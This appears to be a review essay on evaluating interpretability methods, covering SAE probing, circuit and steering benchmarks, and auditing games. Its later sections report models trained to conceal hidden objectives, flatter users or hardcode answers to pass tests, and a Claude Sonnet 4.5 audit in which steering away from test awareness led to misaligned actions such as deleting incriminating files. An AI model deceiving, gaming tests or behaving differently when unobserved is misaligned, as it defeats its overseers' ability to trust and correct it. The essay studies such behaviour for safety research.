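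The 0.3 increase in loss can matter a great deal. Loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word, so an increase of 0.3 multiplies that probability by about 0.74 on (geometric) average, a drop of about a quarter. Loss also falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so a small increase can cancel the gains from a large part of that training.

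Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss by the formula above. They also found that training a language model from scratch to the loss GPT-4 had with the SAE inserted would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. A reader would draw opposite conclusions from these two figures, though both describe the same SAE. Gao and colleagues recommend the compute figure as the more natural one, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 kept only a tenth of its ability, or show which abilities suffered.

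Gao and colleagues also tried measures closer to interpretation, but these had problems too. In one popular method, a language model describes a feature, and the description is scored by how well it predicts when the feature is active. They cite an example from the 2023 work that proposed this kind of score, in which a feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score, even though it also covers phrases like "bus stop". Such scores depend too much on whether a description covers the cases where the feature is active, and too little on whether it excludes other cases. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

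### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith and colleagues instead looked for a task that could be stated without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs would be useful for ambitious purposes later, they should make something possible now. The task had to have an objective result, matter to other people, and give SAEs a plausible advantage.

They settled on detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. The task was difficult because the test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts. Some of the harmful training prompts contained jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The data also included decoys, prompts that contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such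 as the number of words in it. The training set had 4,046 prompts and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850.

The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations. The SAE probes could use only a few features. The team expected this restriction to help the SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

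The reverse happened. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About twenty features together fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information, which a high average reconstruction score would not have revealed. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations scored within about 0.002 of one on the originals for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

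Smith and colleagues note that the comparison was unfair to SAEs in one way. While preparing the data, they noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar spurious differences between the datasets before running the test, so the linear probe benefited from a clean-up that the SAEs had made possible. The linear probe was also close to perfect, so the best an SAE could have achieved was a tie.

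Sam Marks, whose own research uses SAEs to remove biases from classifiers, raised a deeper objection in the comments on the post. Even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts, with nothing missing, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification, not about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for SAE probes to do slightly worse, but that the large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team concedes part of Marks's point in the post, where they say they had become "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should win here.

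So the experiment is good evidence for using a linear probe to detect harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. Harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, and the linear probe may have found a useful mixture of many concepts.

### More than a hundred datasets

A single task can be a poor test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 classification tasks, from recognising the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The study wasn't fully independent of DeepMind's, since two of its five authors also co-wrote the DeepMind post.

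It tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had good methods. For each task, the researchers trained five kinds of conventional probe on the activations, as well as probes on 16 or 128 selected SAE features. They chose the best method on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another, first with the SAE probes among the options and then without. Using separate data for the choice matters because, with enough SAE probes to choose from, some will beat the baselines on the test data by luck.

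With plenty of clean data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this and went on to test conditions where a good set of concepts ought to matter more. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels at random, and changed the kind of text between training and testing. Where they could not trust the data used for selection, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

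A feature that looks clear can be narrower than its label suggests. One labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French words at all. The label was right for the text it was based on, as the labels for BERT's neuron 221 had been.

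The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look more successful than it is. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage on a single dataset for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last word, where SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes, but not the baselines, use the whole prompt, the share rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. It dropped to 8.7% when they added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt.

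The result most relevant to the trade-off curve comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. If the field had been making progress by improving its metrics, the later designs should have made better probes. Under normal conditions they did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread between SAEs. The harder conditions also showed a possible small improvement. These results are compatible with either slow progress or no progress.

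Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is itself a proxy. Even a model's "true" features, if someone could list them, might help a classifier only a little, so the researchers call their work one rigorous data point rather than a general verdict on SAEs.

### Known features and random ones

Testing directly whether SAEs find the right features requires activations whose features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created such activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four leading SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, neither of which is known for a real model.

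In the version closer to real models, some features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is a perfect copy. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones.

The feature frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used help to explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much of its input while recovering so few of the features. The most common 9% of features account for nearly three-fifths of all feature activations. Training rewards an SAE for getting these right, but hardly at all for capturing a feature that appears once in 100,000 inputs. This seriously limits the use of SAEs for finding rare, dangerous behaviours.

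Rarity is only part of the explanation. When all the features were equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost nothing. One of them found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. Many different sets of directions can approximate the same activations, just as many circuits could compute XOR, and apparently only TopK's strict limit on active features pushed training towards the right set. The experiment therefore shows that designs with similar reconstruction scores can differ enormously in how many features they recover, not that SAEs in general can't recover them.

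Its features were also random and independent, while concepts in language tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. They also ran a test with correlated features, and TopK again did best.

For real models, they used a check similar to the weight-randomisation test that some saliency maps had failed. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one part held at or near random values. In the "frozen decoder" version, every feature keeps a random direction, and training can only change when the feature is used. In the "frozen encoder" version, what each feature responds to is random, apart from a threshold, and training can only change the directions. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stays at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0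 means perpendicular). If the standard metrics detect real features, a fully trained SAE should score much better on them than these three versions.

The table gives the results for one design, BatchTopK, at one layer. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

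| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on a fourth measure, how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active.

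Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric, so getting a match on each one requires picking the best baseline for that metric. Their appendix reports significance tests for two SAE designs, each compared with five frozen variants at three layers (two in Gemma 2 2B and one in Llama 3 8B). The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

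The soft-frozen SAE, the baseline that did best, is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction of interest. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. The soft-frozen SAE's high scores may partly reflect real features that it learned while staying close to its starting point.

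The two fully frozen baselines are harder to dismiss, particularly on probing. With 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses only the best one. A trained SAE beats a half-random one by 0.03 on this metric, so a difference of 0.01 between two trained designs means very little. These results are enough to support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the standard metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They say explicitly that this is not a verdict against SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design also train the frozen versions and report the gaps.

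### Why DeepMind changed course

Korznikov's results came too late to influence DeepMind. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results were disheartening but not reason enough to change direction. They also gave weight to several other groups' failures: Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, a study that tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge, and AxBench, a comparison of steering methods. They listed flaws in the SAEs too. Weak activations often seemed meaningless. In "feature absorption", a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers, so its label is wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Most of the successes they knew of that had been properly compared with baselines came from narrow or contrived tasks.

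The team based its conclusion on the overall pattern, because any one failure might have come from a badly chosen task. It argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, convincing cases where they beat the alternatives should be easier to find. It guessed that the field had invested too much in SAEs, since the investment had made most sense when they looked as if they might transform everything else. The team kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to researching them if someone made progress on their main flaws. Later in 2025, it made a wider change of strategy along the same lines.

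The post acknowledges that a practical test can settle little. The researchers started with a method and looked for a use for it, which they compare to having a hammer and looking for a nail. A single success may come from a lucky choice of task, and SAEs that fail on one task may still work on others that matter more. Even several successes may not justify the cost of training SAEs. A method can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. The researchers still consider practical tests one of the better sources of evidence available, and want to see more of them.

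They advise people still working on SAEs to do much less "hill-climbing" on the trade-off curve. They recommend picking a known flaw, working out why it occurs, changing the SAE to fix it, and checking that the flaw has shrunk. Their example was Matryoshka SAEs, where a small change to the training objective had considerably reduced feature absorption. This approach replaces one general score with many specific ones, which makes progress harder to summarise but gives each number a clear meaning.

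Marks thought that some of the evidence should count against interpretability in general, not only SAEs. When a simple method matches an SAE, people learn that the SAE's earlier success was less impressive than it looked and that the task needed less interpretability than they had assumed. He thought linear probes taught this second lesson when researchers used them only as classifiers, without examining what the probe's direction means. On that view, DeepMind's result is a success for low-compute monitoring and a mild disappointment for interpretability. At least one of the post's contributors agreed and said they had become less optimistic about the field as a whole.

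### Finding concepts nobody asked for

The ICML paper *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results on SAEs come from tasks where the researcher already has a concept in mind and wants a tool that acts on it, such as probing, steering and unlearning, while the positive results come from tasks where the researcher doesn't. Many other tools work well when the concept is known. A probe can learn it from labelled examples, and a chat model will usually discuss the Golden Gate Bridge when asked. An SAE is at a disadvantage on these tasks because its copy of the activations can't contain more information than the original. But an SAE can supply a list of candidate concepts without being given one to look for, which a probe can't do.

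Their main example is finding what popular news headlines have in common, using data on how much readers engaged with each headline. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each feature. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. More of these hypotheses held up in statistical tests than those from other methods, including simply asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

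Their other example comes from Anthropic, which used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was active, and so was a feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the line. Intervening on the features confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. To train a probe for this, researchers would have had to suspect it already.

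Peng and colleagues also explain why unreliable features do less damage here. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the SAE, so a wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to check. If the "protest" feature misses half the headlines about protests, a detector built on it fails, but researchers can still properly test whether protest headlines attract readers.

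This is a good argument, and it fits DeepMind's experience with the question marks, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence it is meant to explain. It rests mostly on a few case studies, and Movva also led the work on headlines. Simpler methods can also be used for discovery. In one of Kantamneni's datasets, an SAE feature revealed that the AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments of other text and found the same thing by looking at where it responded most strongly. Marks mentions an auditing exercise in which plain semantic search did surprisingly well at a task that had seemed to favour SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers was unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training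 beforehand.

Checking suggestions afterwards also catches only false discoveries, not concepts that the SAE never suggested. In Korznikov's artificial data, the missing features were mostly the rare ones. A social scientist who wants new ideas about headlines can tolerate these omissions, but a safety auditor who finds nothing alarming among an SAE's features can't conclude that the model is safe, because none of the published metrics measures how much the SAE missed.

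The division between known and unknown concepts isn't absolute either. Peng and colleagues cite newer work in which SAEs steer models well if researchers choose the features carefully. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He expects more from cases where people know which concept is causing trouble but have no data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had come to rely on gender, and the researchers couldn't use the training data to separate gender from profession. They removed the gender-related SAE features by hand, which worked well. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, and he took this to suggest that the task had been too easy to be a good test.

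## Testing methods against known answers, simple rivals and real tasks

Interpretability researchers have also built shared tests that check a method's results against something outside the method. Some tests use a model whose mechanism the researchers already know. Others compare the method with a simpler alternative, such as telling the model what to do, or apply it to a practical task, such as diagnosing a fault in a model. A method can pass any of these tests without explaining much, so the value of passing depends on what the test requires.

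### Circuits with an answer key

Researchers can know the correct circuit in advance if they make the model themselves. Miller and colleagues used a tiny model compiled from a readable program. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) followed an earlier project, InterpBench, and trained a network to solve the name task with a circuit they had chosen. They then tested ten versions of circuit-finding methods on it, each of which ranked the network's connections by importance. A version's score was the chance that it ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

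Most of these methods build on activation patching, which replaces one connection's activation with the one from a counterfactual input, such as a similar sentence with different names, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Testing every connection separately is very slow in a large model. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A slower variant uses integrated gradients, repeating the calculation in several steps to get a better estimate.

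One of the estimates scored 0.81 on the planted circuit, while exact patching scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored lower because it took so long to run that they had to use fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, though removing several together can have a different effect.

The planted circuit is a small part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which mostly uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its main tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Researchers had already studied the name task and arithmetic heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the two question sets, which hardly anyone had studied, because a method tuned on familiar tasks may fail elsewhere.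 GPT-2 small gets 92% of the names right but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions, so there is little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit.

For these models there is no answer key, and the circuit track goes back to faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that the choice of size doesn't decide the result. They then compute the circuit-model distance,

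CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*,

where *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share *k* of the connections. A CMD of 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. A companion measure uses the area under *f*(*k*) and rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model.

Randomly chosen circuits have a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 small. The formula gives this figure if a random half of the model recovers nothing. The gap then stays at 1 up to *k* = 0.5, which adds 0.5 to the CMD, and falls linearly to 0 at *k* = 1, which adds another 0.25.

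| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Name task, GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Name task, Qwen 2.5 (CMD) | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
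| With integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average. Mueller and colleagues say results like these increase their confidence in the field's progress, and the Qwen column supports this view. In that column, attribution patching reduced the distance from 0.72 to 0.15, and its refinements reduced it to 0.02 or less.

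The methods would have ranked differently on the planted circuit, however. Information flow routes compares components' outputs with other components' inputs and never intervenes on the model. It found the planted circuit as well as the overall winner did, but barely beat random circuits on Qwen. Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 small and worst on the planted circuit. One planted model isn't enough to show whether faithfulness or recovery of a planted circuit is the better measure. A network trained to contain a chosen circuit may be unusually tidy, or a high faithfulness score may not mean that a method found the right circuit.

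The CMD is also a poor measure of whether a person could read the circuit. If one method needed 1% of the connections to match the model and another needed 5%, their scores would differ by only about 0.03, because the formula covers circuits of all sizes, up to 100% of the connections. Methods that search with the same kind of counterfactual inputs as the test also have an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

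MIB has a private test set to discourage overfitting, which for the name task contains names and objects absent from the public data. But people can still improve the score without learning much about the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a public competition using MIB, found that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Both are sensible ways to get a better circuit, but even the best circuit in the competition is only a list of connections, and someone must still work out what they do.

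### Carrying the one

MIB's other track starts from a proposed algorithm, as one of the XOR tests did, and each method is used to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For addition problems, the variable is whether a 1 is carried. The model should carry a 1 in "17 + 25" and answer 42, but "30 + 47" has nothing to carry. If a method has found the carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that change the output as the algorithm predicts.

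For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter at that position. Mueller and colleagues separate these two variables with a counterfactual question that changes both the position and the letters. Suppose the original question has options A to D, and the counterfactual has options P to S with the right answer in second place. Copying the position from the counterfactual should produce "B", while copying the letter should produce "Q".

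The table gives average scores across layers. Distributed alignment search learns directions in activation space from examples of how the variable should behave. The next two methods select from existing units, either neurons (here, single numbers in an activation vector) or SAE features. The last method swaps the entire activation vector. The countries column comes from RAVEL, an older test of whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing others.

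| Method | Answer position, multiple choice, Gemma 2 | Answer position, science questions, Gemma 2 | Country of a city, Gemma 2 | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 76 | 57 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 63 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 51 | 54 | 49 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 43 | 49 | 35 |

SAE features did worse than the neurons they are meant to improve on. This agrees with the SAE probing results and has the same limit: the researchers already knew which variable they wanted. Only distributed alignment search could build its features for that variable, so Mueller and colleagues treat its score as an upper reference point for methods that have to find features without such help.

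A high score in one layer can also be trivial. Swapping the whole vector in the best layer changed the answer letter correctly 100% of the time in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The vector in that layer contains the answer, so swapping it copies the answer too. The position variable is a better test because a method has to transfer it without transferring the letter.

On addition, every method performed at chance on Gemma 2 and showed only faint signs of success on Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the methods failed to find the carried 1 or whether these models add without one, an ambiguity that wouldn't arise in a model with a planted mechanism.

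This track comes closer to testing understanding, because a pass supports a particular account of what the model computes. That support covers only questions the model answers correctly, since Mueller and colleagues removed the others. A flexible method may also construct the variable during its own training instead of finding one the model uses, which was the same risk at issue in the earlier dispute over dormant pathways. In the BlackboxNLP competition, methods with non-linear functions improved the scores substantially. They may have found variables that linear methods miss, but they also had more freedom to fit the test.

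### Steering against a plain request

If researchers have found the direction for a concept, they should be able to use it to steer the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with asking the model to include the concept. It used Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and tested two layers in each, with 500 concepts sampled per layer. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 training examples that contain it, and the Gemma model being steered wrote 72 responses used as examples without it.

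In the steering test, models had to follow ordinary instructions while mentioning a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction gets no points.

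The detection test measures how well a method distinguishes passages that contain a concept from passages that don't. A score of 0.5 is again chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
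| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin. Its lead grew with model size, as its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one while most of the steering methods hardly gained. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented for the paper, came closest among the methods that steer with a single direction. It learns one direction jointly for detecting and steering. Difference in means, a much simpler method, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

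A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily produce it when used for steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled data raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

A method that counts words scored 0.914 on detection without using the model's internals. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text written by language models. A method could therefore do well on the detection test by responding to giveaway words.

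The steering test is harder to pass on vocabulary alone, but it measures only control. Prompting wins without explaining how the model works. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, which makes prompting a very strong rival. Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks among the weaknesses of prompting, but their test uses ordinary instructions, with no user trying to talk the model out of the concept. The result is good evidence that prompting is the better way to get a model to mention a bridge, but weaker evidence about whether the directions are real.

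SAEs were also handicapped by their concept labels, which came from an automatic pipeline and often described single words, missing more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that this was partly to blame for the SAEs' results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tags users had given the posts on which it was active. They also dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each one they kept.

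With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA on the same kind of test. That would move them from near the bottom of the ranking to the middle, though still behind prompting. But the two studies selected concepts differently. Wu and colleagues scored the SAE on every concept in a sample. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags that passed their filters, so an SAE wasn't penalised for concepts it had missed. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well and that bad labels had hidden this, but not that someone who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it.

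In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) credit AxBench and MIB with beginning to correct a shortage of rigorous comparisons. They also point out that many mechanistic studies of language models look only at the next word, while people use these models to write long answers; AxBench, at least, scores whole answers.

### Looking for planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden problem and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in its training reward, and then to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams detected the objective. The game resembles a real audit more closely than a benchmark of circuits does. But four teams and one model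 are too few to show which tools made the difference, and researchers can't repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only researchers from Anthropic. They trained each version on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop it from admitting the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged any guess correct.

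With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools worked from outside the target model and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. One had the target continue raw text with no chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which raised success to 53.2%.

Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall, with a success rate of 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent believed these false confessions.

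SAEs had one clear success, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better, including two that needed no access to the model's internals and succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts each. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with eleven others, to develop their tools, so the result is weak evidence of how an SAE would perform on an unfamiliar model.

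Another model hardcoded answers to impossible programming problems so that they would pass the tests. The SAE's features gave the agent a useful clue by mentioning competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the hardcoding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool supplies good evidence but its user can't turn it into the right hypothesis. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Auditing scores therefore measure a tool and an investigator together, and a tool that scored low in early 2026 may score higher with a better agent.

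A high score may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. One model had been trained to praise Anthropic researchers, and when the agent had it write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue was useful, but it came from the conversations used to plant the behaviour. Having models continue raw text also worked best on those trained on documents. A behaviour that arose gradually in ordinary training might leave no such clues. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

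The known answers can also be wrong, because a model trained to have a behaviour may seldom show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen 3 14B. Only seven passed. Judging by that control, the 13 appear to be the smaller Qwen versions released with the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did, which is a weaker requirement. If a model seldom misbehaves, an agent that reports nothing wrong with it is still marked as having failed, perhaps unfairly.

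Success in these games shows that a tool is useful to an auditor, but not necessarily that anyone understands the model or even that looking inside it helped. *Pando* (2026) points out that an auditor can often obtain the hidden information by prompting, so an interpretability tool may contribute little to the success of an auditor who uses it. In *Pando*'s own test, auditors look for a hidden decision rule instead of a hidden fact, and the models differ in how they have learned to explain themselves.

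### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Companies also audit models in which nobody has planted anything. A model may recognise the test and behave better because of it, which is a serious difficulty. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, an outside tester, Apollo Research, found that the model had low rates of deception. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested.

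Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to investigate this by examining the model's internals. The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as a model deleting evidence against itself while nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, and in more than 80% it also wrote that the situation looked like a test.

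The researchers trained an SAE on one of the model's layers and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misalignment, features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were more active in the final version. For the honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the features weren't just responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

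To look for an effect on behaviour, they then steered the model away from ten SAE features and four other directions that seemed related to being tested, one at a time. One of the four was the difference between the model's activations on a sentence saying that the assistant is being tested and on one saying that it is having a conversation. All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the honeypots, though most of the 14 gave rates of 1–5% or zero.

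As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. These also reduced talk of testing, though by less, and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the chosen features did more than disturb the model. The evidence is weaker for the four other directions, whose strength the researchers hadn't standardised in the same way. The highest figure is the best of 14 attempts on 100 prompts, and the researchers tuned the steering strengths for the largest effect that kept the model coherent, so the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight.

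Other results make the 8–9% less alarming. Even at that rate, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without any steering. In a test about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's misaligned actions from zero to at most a few of 50 cases, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that much of its improvement was genuine.

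Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit of Claude among their examples of interpretability leading to tested action. The audit was useful, though it provided little understanding. It tested whether Claude's suspicion of being tested affects its conduct, which would be hard to settle from behaviour alone, and it gave Anthropic a reason to call for more realistic tests. A simpler method would be to tell the model that the situation is real, but a model that suspects a test has little reason to believe this. Yet Anthropic says that it doesn't understand the mechanism. Awareness of a test might remind the model of its principles, or the directions used for steering might mix test awareness with good conduct, though the researchers think this second explanation less likely. In one case, steering made the model delete incriminating files without discussing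 whether it should. The researchers suggest that the model may have slipped into taking every available action, or that steering had damaged its reasoning.

The researchers used the features to predict which unsteered responses would be misaligned, and did only slightly better than chance. They had to use an earlier version of the model because the final one produced too few responses that didn't mention tests. Awareness of testing, as these features measure it, therefore explains only a small part of the variation in ordinary behaviour.

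This kind of audit would be easy to game. The company chooses the directions and the steering strength, and a weak push in an irrelevant direction will always make the model look safe. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment without access to the model's activations. Random controls help keep the company from exaggerating an effect, but they don't show whether it missed one. To check for that, the company could plant a known case of test-dependent behaviour in a copy of the model and see whether its method finds it.

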